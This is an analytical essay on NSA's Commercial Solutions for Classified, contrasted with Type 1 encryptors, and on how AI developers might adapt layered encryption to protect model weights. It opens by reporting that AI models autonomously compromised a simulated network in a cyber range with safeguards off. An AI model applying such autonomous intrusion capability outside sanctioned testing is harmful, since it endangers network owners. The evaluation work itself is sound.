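The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. The models did original security research to succeed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

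The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show how they would fare against a monitored gray network. Still, an intelligence service could afford to repeat a $168 attempt thousands of times.

AI may weaken layering more by saving attackers time than by lowering their costs. A single human team has to work through the two gateways in turn, but separate groups of AI agents can work on both at once, so the second layer adds to the attackers' expense but perhaps doesn't delay them. A model that finds a mistake in one IPsec product can also check the other for it immediately. If both manufacturers then publish fixes on the same day, attackers can study the changes to learn how unpatched devices fail, and both layers are exposed until the owner updates at least one of them.

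The manufacturers can use the same models, and they have the original source code and can search it before they release a product. Whether this makes up for the faster attacks depends on how quickly owners install the fixes. Suppose attackers find n usable flaws in each product per year, and each stays open for w years. If the flaws arise at random, each layer is open for a fraction of the year equal to

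f = 1 − e^(−nw).

If the two products' flaws are independent, both layers are open at once for a fraction f². The table uses invented figures.

| Usable flaws per product | Time each stays open | One layer open | Both layers open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 30 days | 15 days a year | 14 hours a year |
| Five every two years | 30 days | 68 days a year | 13 days a year |
| Five every two years | 6 days | 15 days a year | 14 hours a year |
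| Five every two years | 3 days | 7 days a year | 4 hours a year |

If AI finds five times as many flaws and the owner patches no faster, a single layer is open to attack for about five times as long, but both layers are open at once for about 21 times as long, so the second layer loses much of its value. Patching five times faster restores the original level of protection, and patching ten times faster improves on it.

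Patching quickly may be hard in a CSfC solution, because different administrators manage the two layers and updating any single encryptor can stop the link. The 2012 draft leaves the patching schedule to local policy and official vulnerability alerts. An organization with spare encryptors could update one while another carries the traffic.

Older equipment is likely to be most at risk, because its manufacturer may no longer fix its flaws. If the manufacturer of a delisted product has also ended support, a flaw that an AI system finds on the day of delisting could leave that layer open for the whole two-year transition.

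## What the approval proves, compared with Type 1 certification

A gateway on NSA's Components List has passed a commercial laboratory's tests against published requirements, and its manufacturer has signed an agreement with NSA. NSA focuses its own analysis on the design that combines the products, and the customer is responsible for the finished installation. NSA works on a Type 1 device itself, starting early in the device's design, so the choice is partly between one device that NSA has studied closely and two that it has studied much less.

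### How a product reaches the list

A manufacturer that wants to sell a VPN gateway for CSfC first builds it to a protection profile, which sets out the security functions a type of product must have and how a laboratory should test them. In *US NIAP Overview*, NIAP's director, Jon Rolf (2025), counted 52 profiles. The manufacturer then chooses and pays a laboratory. According to NSA, an evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not take more than 180.

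NIAP also recognizes evaluations from other countries in the Common Criteria arrangement, as long as the laboratory used a profile that NIAP has approved. Governments in the arrangement accept one another's product certificates, so a gateway on an American Secret network may have been tested abroad.

If the product passes, NIAP puts it on its own Product Compliant List. CSfC requires a separate application and has stricter terms. Many profiles let a manufacturer choose among several options, and as Rolf explained, NSA may insist on the more secure ones. For example, a gateway that offered only 128-bit AES keys would not meet the CSfC rules even if the profile allowed them.

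The manufacturer also fills in a questionnaire for each product and signs a memorandum of agreement in which it promises to fix vulnerabilities. NSA then adds the product to the Components List, which it updates every two to three weeks. Open-source software can qualify too, if a sponsor takes responsibility for its evaluation and later updates.

### What the laboratory tests

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) is the most detailed independent account of this stage. The office, which audits the Defense Department, found that each manufacturer works closely with one of nine approved laboratories to choose the features to test and the profiles to use. Together they write a "security target," which states the requirements for that product.

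The laboratory then tests the functions in that document. For a VPN gateway, it checks, for example, that the device refuses an expired certificate, rejects an altered packet and drops traffic that no rule permits. NIAP also requires certificates from NIST showing that the product calculates the approved algorithms correctly and has a sound source of randomness. Finally, the laboratory searches public records for known flaws in the product and tests for them. NIAP's staff review the laboratory's report and supporting documents before certifying the product.

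These tests show that the product has the right functions and that they work under test conditions. The tests are much weaker evidence that an expert attacker would find no way in. The profile for network devices doesn't require the laboratory to read the source code, and a search of public records cannot find unpublished flaws. The laboratory also tests a sample that the manufacturer supplies, so the results cannot rule out tampering with other units on their way to customers.

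Certification and testing can miss serious flaws in random number generation. Certifying the computer's source of randomness would not have caught the Debian flaw, which was in the library that used that source. The altered generator in Juniper's firewalls would have passed statistical tests because its output looked random.

### How NIAP certified a gateway under attack

The inspector general's office examined NIAP because attackers broke into Ivanti's Connect Secure gateway on a large scale in the winter of 2023–24. NIAP was evaluating that product and a companion, Policy Secure, at the time.

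| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 5–6, 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for flaws in the two products |
| December 15, 2023 | The laboratory finishes its reports |
| January 10, 2024 | Ivanti discloses two flaws that attackers are already using |
| January 19 | CISA orders civilian agencies to act |
| January 29 | NSA issues its own emergency directive for National Security Systems |
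| February 6 | The laboratory searches again and repeats some tests on patched versions |
| February 8 | Ivanti discloses a fifth flaw |
| February 8 and 14 | Ivanti replaces its earlier patches, which attackers had got around |
| February 23 | NIAP certifies both products |

NIAP officials told the auditors that they had not known about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches. No rule required them to look again before certifying, or to check for directives against a product, even though NSA runs NIAP and had issued one of the directives.

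The laboratory had also never tested Connect Secure as a VPN, although Ivanti sells it as one. Ivanti had chosen the general profile for network devices, which NIAP allowed. NIAP's public list did not make clear which features the laboratory had not tested, so buyers had to work this out from long evaluation documents.

The auditors warned NIAP on May 14, 2024. Both products were still on the list more than 14 months later, on July 30, 2025. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in 2024, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found that newer versions, certified in June 2025, were still listed.

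NIAP has since addressed, or agreed to address, most of these problems. Manufacturers must now choose a profile that covers a product's core feature, and laboratories must search CISA's website. NIAP agreed to do a final check for new flaws before certification, to check for directives, and to show on its list which features were and weren't tested by February 2026. It also gave itself clearer authority to remove products that a law or directive prohibits.

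The case is embarrassing for NIAP, but it did not result in a bad gateway entering CSfC. NSA requires CSfC gateways to pass the VPN gateway tests, and it does not list Connect Secure as one. Ivanti's choice of profile was also unusual, since manufacturers had used a VPN profile for more than 97 percent of the VPN products on NIAP's list. The more general problem is that a certificate describes one version of a product on the day of the last search, and by the following week an attacker may know more than the laboratory did.

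### How an installation gets approved

Two listed gateways are still only parts. An agency that wants to connect two offices has to get the installation registered, and NSA's guidance sets out roughly this order:

1. The agency finds a capability package that fits and contacts NSA before it settles the design or buys equipment. NSA gives it a registration number.
2. It chooses products from the Components List, sets up the system in a controlled way and tests it.
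3. It sends NSA a draft of the registration form, a checklist covering the package's requirements, and network diagrams. NSA's engineers comment on them.
4. The agency's authorizing official signs the final version.
5. NSA checks the documents and sends a letter acknowledging the registration.

For network solutions, the agency must also submit test results, a concept of operations, its policies for issuing certificates and a plan for keeping the service running in an emergency. If the installation cannot meet a rule, NSA must sign a deviation. NSA warns on its program page that deviations discovered at the end can be time-consuming, so it asks customers to contact it early.

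NSA's program handbook describes the authorizing official as the person with the power to accept formal responsibility for running a system at a given level of risk. According to NSA's *Solution Registration*, by signing, the official asserts that the installation complies with the package or has an approved deviation, and accepts the risk of using it.

NSA describes the overall risk as shared. Its Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems assumes the risk inherent in the published design, and the authorizing official answers for whether the installation follows, and keeps following, that design. This division is clear enough when an administrator leaves a forbidden algorithm switched on, but less clear when an attacker finds a new flaw in a listed gateway that the agency configured correctly. The design allows for the loss of one layer, but the agency has to deal with the incident.

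A registration lasts one year. NSA sends reminders 120, 60 and 30 days before it expires, and the agency must submit updated forms to renew it. Until the registration expires, the agency may keep using the edition of the package under which it registered. For example, NSA reissued the Multi-Site Connectivity rules on March 27, 2026, but a site that registered on March 1 of that year could follow the older rules until about March 1, 2027. At renewal, the agency must also switch away from archived products, unless a security risk or another change to the system requires it to act sooner.

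NSA mainly reviews documents at both stages. It can catch a firewall missing from a diagram or an algorithm that the package does not allow, but it relies on the agency's own testers to find firewall rules that don't match the diagram.

### What trusted integrators add

Many agencies don't have staff who can build such a system. NSA keeps a list of trusted integrators, companies that design, assemble, test and support CSfC solutions. Using one is optional, though NSA strongly encourages it.

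An applicant must meet at least one recognized standard for laboratories, quality management or process maturity, and it must be ready to show NSA that it has suitable staff and procedures. At least one team member needs a clearance matching the data the solution will carry. To read classified risk assessments or test for classified vulnerabilities, the applicant needs access to a secure facility, but not its own. It does not need previous experience with CSfC. NSA usually takes about a month to process an application and charges nothing.

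An integrator can contribute practical knowledge that a package cannot, such as which two products work together and which settings break a link. Its cleared staff can also read about weaknesses that the gateway's manufacturer may never hear of. But an integrator cannot approve a solution, and the agency that hires one still bears the risk. The quality standards are a better measure of whether a company works in an orderly way than of how good it is at finding flaws.

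### What NSA does not promise

The published packages give the design and the rules, but NSA's estimate of how well they work is in the classified risk assessments. NSA tells government customers to download these assessments from SIPRNet or from JWICS, the intelligence agencies' network for Top Secret information, or to request a copy. An authorizing official with access can weigh the remaining risks before signing, but outsiders cannot tell whether NSA considers those risks small or merely tolerable.

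NSA approves the algorithms for information up to Top Secret, but it decides case by case whether a particular solution may carry Top Secret data. An agency that gets a Secret link registered may therefore not be able to use the same equipment for Top Secret traffic later.

NSA also offers the packages "as is," without a warranty, so a customer that follows every rule and still loses data gets no claim against the government from the package. This hardly matters between agencies, which would rarely sue one another, but it shows that the package is a design with conditions attached. CNSS's *NSA-Approved Commercial Solution Guidance* (2012) set the main condition at the beginning of the program by allowing a commercial solution to protect classified information when its owner has implemented it properly.

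### What is public about Type 1 certification

The detailed requirements for Type 1 devices are not public, so the comparison must rely on their general features, program histories and manufacturers' accounts. NSA has said that it does not use its Information Assurance Security Requirements Directive, which sets requirements for government-designed equipment, when it creates protection profiles. The two kinds of approval therefore use different standards, and neither can substitute for the other.

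NSA's requirements shape a Type 1 design from an early stage. Nextgov's *JTRS must satisfy NSA info security criteria* (2006) reported on the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of military radios that software could adapt to different uses. General Dynamics had to adjust both hardware and software to meet NSA's requirements, but it avoided major revisions because it had built in those requirements early. A company representative said manufacturers must consider every design detail to get certified.

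Several protections go beyond what the usual test of a commercial gateway covers:

- The device resists tampering. It typically detects when someone opens it and erases its keys.
- It limits emanations, the faint radio and electrical signals that equipment gives off. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Laboratories noticed that a cipher machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope across the room, and that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message. The government's program against such leaks goes by the name TEMPEST.
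- It uses keys from the government's own supply system, which a custodian loads with a special handheld device. A CSfC customer runs certificate authorities instead.
- It may use secret algorithms. Curtiss-Wright's *What is NSA Type 1 Encryption?*, a manufacturer's description, lists one classified and one public family.

CSfC takes some account of the first two dangers. A package or profile may include requirements on tampering and emanations, and NSA says agencies must still follow any other rules on physical security and TEMPEST. But the protection often comes from the room's locks, guards and shielding, while a Type 1 device has more of it built in, a difference that matters most in a vehicle or a tent.

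Certification takes a long time. The Defense Department started the Joint Tactical Radio System program in 1997, and in 2006 Congress's audit office, GAO, described NSA's certification of the system as "lengthy, technically challenging, and still evolving." Defense Daily's *NSA Approves First JTRS WNW-Capable Radio System* reported that NSA certified one of the program's radios, Boeing's Ground Mobile Radio, on March 23, 2012, and that the program for that radio ended on March 31.

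NSA does not deserve all the blame for the fifteen years. The radio had to route voice and data while keeping several classification levels apart, and JPEO JTRS (2012), the office in charge, called it the first certified system of its kind. GAO also cited the difficulty of keeping the military services committed to the program. A simple network encryptor should be easier to certify. Still, the benefit the office cited was that later radios could draw on the work.

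In a smaller, more recent example, the Army planned to replace its handheld key loader with a model that can receive keys over a network and accept newer algorithms. According to the contracting website HigherGov, which summarizes the Army's budget, the project slipped in fiscal year 2025 because integration costs rose and NSA required changes to the hardware's security. The Army moved the start of purchasing to fiscal year 2026.

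### Which device has had the better inspection

An individual Type 1 device has been inspected better than an individual commercial one. NSA can demand changes to the hardware, while a NIAP laboratory mostly checks whether a finished product does what the profile requires. NSA also knows about attacks that it cannot describe to a commercial laboratory.

Advocates of CSfC can accept this and still argue that two ordinary layers can be as good as one excellent layer. In the earlier invented example, where a tenth of the flaws opened both layers, two commercial layers were about seven times safer than one. A single Type 1 device would therefore have to be more than about seven times safer than one commercial gateway to beat the pair. If half of the flaws opened both layers, it would only have to be about twice as safe.

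A single-purpose device with no web page for remote users and no cloud service is quite plausibly seven times better than the firewalls that attackers broke into in recent years. But the CSfC rules also require most of those features to be switched off, so the fair comparison is with a stripped-down gateway. Nobody has published failure rates for either kind of device.

Anyone can buy a commercial gateway and take it apart, including attackers, who can practice on it, and independent researchers, whose discoveries lead to fixes. Type 1 devices are harder to obtain, which slows down both groups. The lack of published flaws in Type 1 devices is therefore poor evidence that they have none.

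### Who could sabotage the equipment

Sabotaging a Type 1 device requires getting past NSA's review, the manufacturer's controls and a custody system that tracks the device from person to person, which is hard for an outsider. An insider at the manufacturer or in the key supply system is more dangerous, because the device is the only layer of encryption and the attacker needs to succeed just once.

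A commercial gateway passes through a long supply chain that NSA doesn't control. Using two different products protects well against a saboteur inside one manufacturer, who can normally reach only one layer, but less well against someone who intercepts both products on their way to the same delivery address. An agency could make such interception harder, at almost no cost, by buying the two layers from different sellers and having them delivered separately.

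### Complexity and operator error

Ignoring spares, a site with one classification level needs one Type 1 encryptor, or two commercial encryptors and two firewalls under CSfC. If each additional level needs its own inner device, a site with n levels needs n Type 1 devices, or n + 3 devices under CSfC. Three extra devices look like a large addition for a small office but a minor one for a headquarters with ten networks. CSfC also needs certificate authorities, separate management workstations and a monitoring system.

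More equipment gives staff more chances to make mistakes, but two layers can tolerate some of them. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that staff configure any given device in a way that removes its protection without anyone noticing. A link with one Type 1 device at each end then has a 4 percent chance of being exposed. A CSfC link with eight devices has a 15 percent chance of having at least one such error, but the data is exposed only if there is one in both encryption layers. The chance of that is about 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 percent.

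On these made-up figures, CSfC has more faults but far fewer disasters. Two things weaken the argument. A Type 1 device gives its operator fewer unsafe settings to choose from, so its error rate should be lower, though it would have to be about 25 times lower to match CSfC on disasters. Mistakes in the two CSfC layers may also be correlated, for instance if both administrators copied their settings from the same faulty template.

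Network engineers already know some of the technology CSfC uses, such as IPsec, but they still need some special training because few have run two separate certificate authorities and a gray network. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals and their suppliers, therefore overstates a reasonable point when it argues that CSfC needs only knowledge of ordinary commercial technology, while Type 1 equipment takes specialized skills.

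### Patching and supply

A commercial manufacturer can publish a fix within days of learning about a flaw, and the CSfC customer can install it under local policy. Changing the security software of a Type 1 device normally involves NSA again. The commercial route is clearly better for a flaw that attackers already know about, but manufacturers sometimes rush their fixes. Ivanti's first patches did not keep attackers out, and an agency that installed them promptly may have assumed too soon that it was safe.

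New functions also arrive faster by the commercial route, though the wait can still be long. In March 2025, Rolf laid out a plan for quantum-resistant products in which NIAP would update its profiles during fiscal year 2025, laboratories would test products in 2026, and the first products would reach users late that year. Any new kind of product has to wait for a profile before its evaluation can start.

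Commercial equipment is generally easier to buy in a hurry, because manufacturers already produce it for banks and telephone companies. But the choice is narrower than it looks from NIAP's totals. NIAP completed 81 evaluations in fiscal year 2024, and about half were of network devices. According to Rolf's slides, 16 of these covered a product only as a network device, and seven included the VPN gateway functions that an IPsec layer needs. An agency then has to find two products that form a valid pair.

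A Type 1 buyer depends on a few manufacturers and on the government's key system. That can make it hard to equip a new unit quickly. In return, the buyer doesn't have to replace a working encryptor because a manufacturer let its commercial listing lapse.

### Sharing with allies

Curtiss-Wright's sales page, *NSA Commercial Solutions For Classified*, describes CSfC as ideal for coalitions because it uses commercial cryptography and avoids the US arms-export rules. Type 1 devices are subject to those rules.

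NSA's own answer is much more restrictive. An agency may use CSfC for classified exchanges with foreign partners only if the United States owns and operates every component. NSA says it is exploring a design in which the partner runs its own end. For now, an American office can place its own equipment in an allied headquarters, but it cannot have the ally buy the same two gateways and connect.

Both statements can be true, because permission to export a device is separate from permission to use it for secrets. But a coalition planner who read only the sales page could assume that the first includes the second. If the government agrees to release Type 1 equipment to an ally, each side can hold its own device and use compatible keys. That agreement may be slow to get, and the ally has to accept American custody rules.

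### Price

The public evidence on price comes mostly from people who sell the equipment. An article in Military Embedded Systems, taken from Curtiss-Wright's website, puts CSfC at "a fraction of the cost" of Type 1 certification, which it says typically takes several years and millions of dollars. The AFCEA article says instead that CSfC costs more up front but becomes much cheaper after several years.

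They probably refer to different costs. A company that develops a new Type 1 product pays for its certification, while an agency that buys an existing Type 1 encryptor pays only a share of that cost through the purchase price. For that agency, one expensive box may well cost less than four cheaper ones plus their management systems. The later savings would come from simpler custody and ordinary support contracts.

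An agency gets those savings only if the equipment lasts long enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that CSfC costs an agency $100,000 more at the start and saves it $25,000 a year. The agency breaks even after four years. If NSA archives one of the products in the third year and the agency spends $40,000 on a replacement, it breaks even after about five and a half years. A George Washington University thesis, *Predicting Total Life Cycle Cost for Commercial Solutions for Classified*, argues that the rapid progress of commercial technology is a benefit of CSfC but also raises its cost, because the Defense Department's procedures are slow and rigid.

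### When an enemy captures a device

Stealing a commercial gateway reveals no secret design, because the same model is sold commercially. After a theft, the agency revokes the device's certificates, removes any keys it shared with other devices, and buys a replacement. The immediate danger is a gateway that is still running, with live keys in its memory and working connections to other sites. Commercial equipment often has weaker defenses than Type 1 equipment against someone who opens it while it is running.

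A captured Type 1 device should erase its keys, but its hardware and any classified algorithms may still interest a foreign government. Designers assume that some devices will be captured, so they make the security depend on the keys. In January 1968, North Korea seized the US Navy ship *Pueblo* with several cipher machines aboard. The machines alone should not have let anyone read American messages. But around that time, a Navy communications specialist named John Walker began selling keys to the Soviet Union, which made the combined loss far worse than the loss of either the machines or the keys alone.

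On phones and laptops, CSfC's Data at Rest package can keep files secret if the device is lost, well enough that the device counts as unclassified, but it does not protect the device from alteration. A thief who cannot read the disk could change the startup software, return the laptop and wait for its owner to type in both passwords. Each organization must therefore decide how long a device can be out of an authorized user's control before it counts as lost. This may be harder to decide when the device comes back, as with a laptop left in a hotel room for an hour.

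### Using both kinds of equipment

An organization can use both methods. Type 1 encryptors suit fixed links that carry the most sensitive traffic for many years, and equipment that an enemy might capture while it is running. CSfC suits laptops, temporary offices and users who need current commercial devices.

Joining the two methods on one route needs more care. Suppose site A sends data to site B through CSfC, and B sends it on to site C through HAIPE encryptors. NSA does not consider this a CSfC solution and calls it "not a typical, or necessarily recommended" arrangement. The data becomes readable at B, so an intruder there doesn't need to break either method. An eavesdropper can also attack whichever half of the route is weaker. If each half has a 0.7 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.4 percent.

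Putting one inside the other would instead lower the risk, because an attacker would need to break both. If an agency wrapped a Type 1 tunnel in a commercial one with a 5 percent chance of failing, and their flaws were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.007 × 0.05, or about 0.035 percent. That is a twentieth of the figure for either method alone. Independence is also easier to believe here than for two commercial gateways, because the devices come from different kinds of manufacturer, take their keys from different systems and may use different algorithms.

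The agency would still have to follow the Type 1 custody rules, and it would have to manage certificates and patches for a commercial gateway as well. It would also need approval for a design outside the published packages. That is too much trouble for a traveling official's laptop, but it could be reasonable for a few permanent links whose recorded traffic would still be valuable in 25 years.

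## What a private AI developer can obtain or copy

A company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, needs to keep the models' weights secret. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. NSA approves CSfC only for protecting government information, so the company cannot get approval to use it for weights. But it can buy most of the same products and copy most of the design from documents that NSA publishes.

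### Who can register a solution

NSA describes its typical CSfC clients as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the military services and other federal agencies. NSA's *CSfC handbook* also addresses integrators and product manufacturers, but only as suppliers to those clients. Registration covers solutions that run on a National Security System (NSS) or protect information that comes from one, so a company without such a system has no solution to register.

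A company can come to operate a national security system through a contract, since the legal definition includes systems that a contractor operates for an agency. An AI developer that runs a model on classified military data could therefore use CSfC for that work. But a government contracting office or an already cleared prime contractor must first sponsor the company and justify its access to classified information, according to *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears contractors' facilities. DCSA then confirms that the company needs this access to perform a classified contract, without considering the value of the company's own secrets.

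A contractor needs a government customer for CSfC because an authorizing official has to sign the registration and accept the risk. NSA's answers to frequently asked questions contain no separate rule on sponsors for CSfC.

The resulting approval would be of little use for the company's commercial models. Sending the weights over the registered link would put them on a classified network, where every user needs a clearance and files are difficult to remove. The company also cannot get the weights classified just by asking, because Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

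A company may be able to receive some classified warnings without a contract. Federal regulations on eCFR describe a program under which critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and power plants, have cleared employees and report to the Department of Homeland Security. If an AI developer qualified, a few of its staff could learn about threats to its network, but they would still have no authority to register a CSfC solution.

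### Using the design at one's own risk

NSA has not forbidden anyone to copy the design. It warned on the March 2012 draft that use outside government systems was at the data owner's risk, which implies that it expected some outside use. NSA left the warning off the cover of version 1.0 that August, but this did not extend the program to anyone new. Works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States, so a company may also reuse the text of a package in its own security rules.

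"Own risk" means that the company bears all of the risk, which a registered customer would share with NSA.

The products are easier to obtain than the approval, because the Components List is public and anyone can buy the gateways on it. A company with offices abroad must follow US export rules for commercial encryption, which are less strict than those for Type 1 devices.

### What the copier lacks

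The most important missing document is the classified risk assessment. NSA wrote in the 2012 draft that the assessment covers the feasible attacks on the design and the measures that can counter them, and required every authorizing official to receive a copy. A company that has only the public package can follow the rules, but it often doesn't know the reasons for them, so it has trouble judging which ones it could safely relax.

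An AI developer that copies a package will probably want to change something in it. When a registered customer departs from a package, NSA devotes staff time to deciding whether the resulting risk is tolerable. A developer that copies the package has to decide this without NSA's assessment.

A private company that copies a design also gets fewer warnings. NSA learns from registration which sites use which design, and the 2012 draft said those sites would receive information about significant vulnerabilities in approved products. NSA now lists risk notifications from the National Manager, with advice on countermeasures, among the program's safeguards. The company has to rely on the manufacturers and on CISA's public directives. It can also watch for products that NSA removes from the Components List, although NSA may remove a product for reasons unrelated to security, such as an expired evaluation.

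Outside inspection is easier to replace. In the 2012 draft, NSA reserved the right to inspect and test any solution and interview its staff, and required a compliance audit every three years. The draft also contains a detailed test plan that anyone can use. Testers record every cable and compare the result with the approved diagram. They look for any wire that would let data leave the red or gray network without passing through the encryptors, and they try to log in with default passwords. A company could hire one of NSA's trusted integrators to do this work. The integrator's cleared staff may have read the classified assessments, but they cannot tell the company what is in them.

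In exchange, a developer that copies the design gains some freedom. It doesn't have to file yearly forms, and it can adopt quantum-resistant algorithms before NSA requires them, add a third layer of encryption, or drop a suspect product the day it learns of a problem.

### RAND's five security levels

The fullest public attempt to adapt NSA's double encryption for AI developers grew out of a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The report, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

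| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
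| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

In March 2025 a nonprofit group, the SL5 Task Force, set out to turn the top security level into requirements a company could carry out. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists a technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes among the group's planned results. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. They mainly have in mind a company that has nearly automated its own AI research, whose models may then be worth more for internal use than as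 a product.

The draft keeps RAND's description of the attacker, including the 1,000 people and the billion dollars. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware, and supplements NIST's general catalog of security controls.

### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The network in the draft has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but may include several data centers and remote offices. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two inline network encryptors, in series, at each connection between facilities. An inline encryptor, such as a TACLANE, is installed on the line and encrypts whatever passes through it. The two must come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's hardware, firmware or key management does not compromise both.

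The draft cites NSA's "Rule of Two" for this. That is an informal name for the layering in CSfC, and it leaves out much of what NSA requires, since most of the rules in NSA's packages deal with the independence of the layers, not the number of devices.

The draft's rule on suppliers is stricter than NSA's because it makes no exception that would allow two products from one manufacturer. A buyer therefore has to check who makes each product, since the brand may belong to a different company. The French company Thales, for example, has sold encryptors made by the Australian company Senetas.

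### What FIPS 140-3 level 3 tests

Each encryptor must also contain a cryptographic module validated to at least level 3 of FIPS 140-3. The module is the part of the product that holds the keys and does the encrypting, and it may be the whole device or a single card inside it. An independent laboratory tests the module in 11 areas, and the lowest rating in any area becomes the overall level.

At level 1, the module must run approved algorithms correctly on ordinary hardware. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show when someone has tampered with the module, and operators must log in under an authorized role. The main additions at level 3 are:

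- a strong enclosure, and circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door
- a separate identity for each operator, so that two administrators cannot share one login
- restrictions on moving unencrypted keys in and out, for example by splitting them or using a protected channel
- protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, which an attacker could use to cause errors, or tests showing that such conditions do not compromise the module

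At level 4, the module must detect physical intrusion from any direction and resist deliberately caused faults.

Level 3 therefore helps most against someone who can touch the device, such as a thief, a dishonest technician or a spy who opens it in transit. It helps much less against the attacks that have broken commercial gateways, most of which came over a network through a web service or login page. The draft already requires the encryptors to be in guarded rooms where nobody may be alone, so its strictest product requirement addresses a danger that those rooms also reduce.

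Testing for a FIPS level 3 certificate concentrates on the cryptographic module, while the NIAP evaluation that CSfC requires also covers the behavior of the whole gateway. The draft does not require a NIAP evaluation, so a careful company should ask manufacturers for both.

Validation also applies only to particular versions of a product. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw in the module, the new version may need further review before the certificate covers it. Until then, the AI developer may have to choose between a validated encryptor with a known flaw and a corrected one without a valid certificate. It should install the corrected version if it is defending against a state that already knows about the flaw.

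### What the draft keeps from CSfC and what it omits

The table compares the draft with NSA's multi-site design.

| Feature | CSfC | SL5 draft 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryptors in series | Required | Required, and more are allowed |
| Different manufacturers | Usually, with exceptions that NSA reviews | Always |
| Different operating systems | Required | No rule |
| Separate certificate authorities | Required where a layer uses certificates | No rule |
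| Separate administrators for each layer | Required | Two people must approve sensitive operations, but the same two may manage both layers |
| Separate management networks | Required | No rule |
| Firewall between the encryptors | Required | No rule |
| Monitoring | A separate annex covers the gray network | General monitoring for theft, with no rule for the stretch between encryptors |
| Product testing | NIAP evaluation and NSA's list | FIPS 140-3 level 3 |
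| Approved algorithms | CNSA | Any that FIPS allows |
| Final approval | Authorizing official, then registration with NSA | The company's own security chief or site manager |

Some of these gaps should close. Thiergart and colleagues say that the complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret information, which will add rules on logs, monitoring and division of duties. It is also reasonable for a document about long preparation times to leave out a second certificate authority or a firewall, since neither takes years to obtain.

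But general rules alone will not keep the two layers separate. A company could divide its administrators' duties properly and still use one team, one management console and one certificate authority for both encryptors. NSA's rules remove these shared weak points. The draft's reason for using two devices is supplier-specific flaws, but NSA also worried about operator mistakes, which a second supplier does not prevent.

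The draft also has no rule on algorithms, so two certified encryptors could meet its requirements and fall short of NSA's. FIPS allows key exchanges that a quantum computer could break, as well as 128-bit AES keys. A company that wants its recorded traffic to stay secret for decades has to choose the algorithms itself.

The draft is stricter than CSfC about buildings. All equipment on the network must be in a Red Zone, a room built to the government's standard for its most sensitive intelligence, without windows or wireless devices. This would protect the cable between the two encryptors, although the draft has no separate term for a gray network. ("Red" also means something slightly different here. It refers to any area where someone could reach protected information, not to a network that carries it unencrypted.)

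The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires traffic from a weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, to travel in a protected distribution system whenever it leaves the Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. This rule needs clarifying because, taken literally, it would require guarded conduit all the way from a data center in Texas to a researcher in San Francisco reading a model's answer. The draft elsewhere describes these systems as a measure for nearby connections, so the rule is probably meant only for those.

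### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues ask whether level 3 encryptors are good enough against the attacker they describe, or whether Type 1 devices are needed. They call Type 1 the higher standard and write that it "may be preferable" if the government cooperates, noting that government contractors already have access to such devices. But an agency supplies the devices and keys for the agency's own work, so a contractor would probably need separate permission to protect its commercial model weights with them.

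The draft proposes two encryptors but leaves open whether any number of validated encryptors can secure a long-distance connection between weight enclaves against a state. For now, it prohibits direct network connections between enclaves and requires large transfers, such as a complete set of weights, to go on encrypted physical media.

As in CSfC, a failed encryptor would stop all traffic on the link, which conflicts with the draft's aim of keeping systems available. The draft does not yet specify a backup.

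Thiergart and colleagues also doubt the value of a company's approval of its own facilities. In the draft, the chief security officer or a site manager replaces the government official who accredits a secure room. CSfC also relies on the customer's own authorizing official, but NSA reviews that official's paperwork, and the official does not work for a company racing competitors to release a product. A security chief who refuses to approve a data center may hold up billions of dollars of equipment. An outside assessor allowed to publish failed results would reduce this pressure but would still lack NSA's classified knowledge.

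Vetting staff presents the same difficulty. The draft replaces government clearances with five private "sensitivity levels," based on a disclosure form modeled on the government's and, at the upper levels, on interviews. But a private employer cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. This weakens any copy of CSfC, because two trusted administrators, one from each layer, could together defeat both layers, and a state with a billion dollars can afford to recruit them.

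### What AI companies have done since 2024

Security staff from the leading companies helped with the draft. Its acknowledgments name Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Vijay Bolina, former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at NSA. Thiergart and colleagues caution that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and their contributions do not commit their employers to adopting it.

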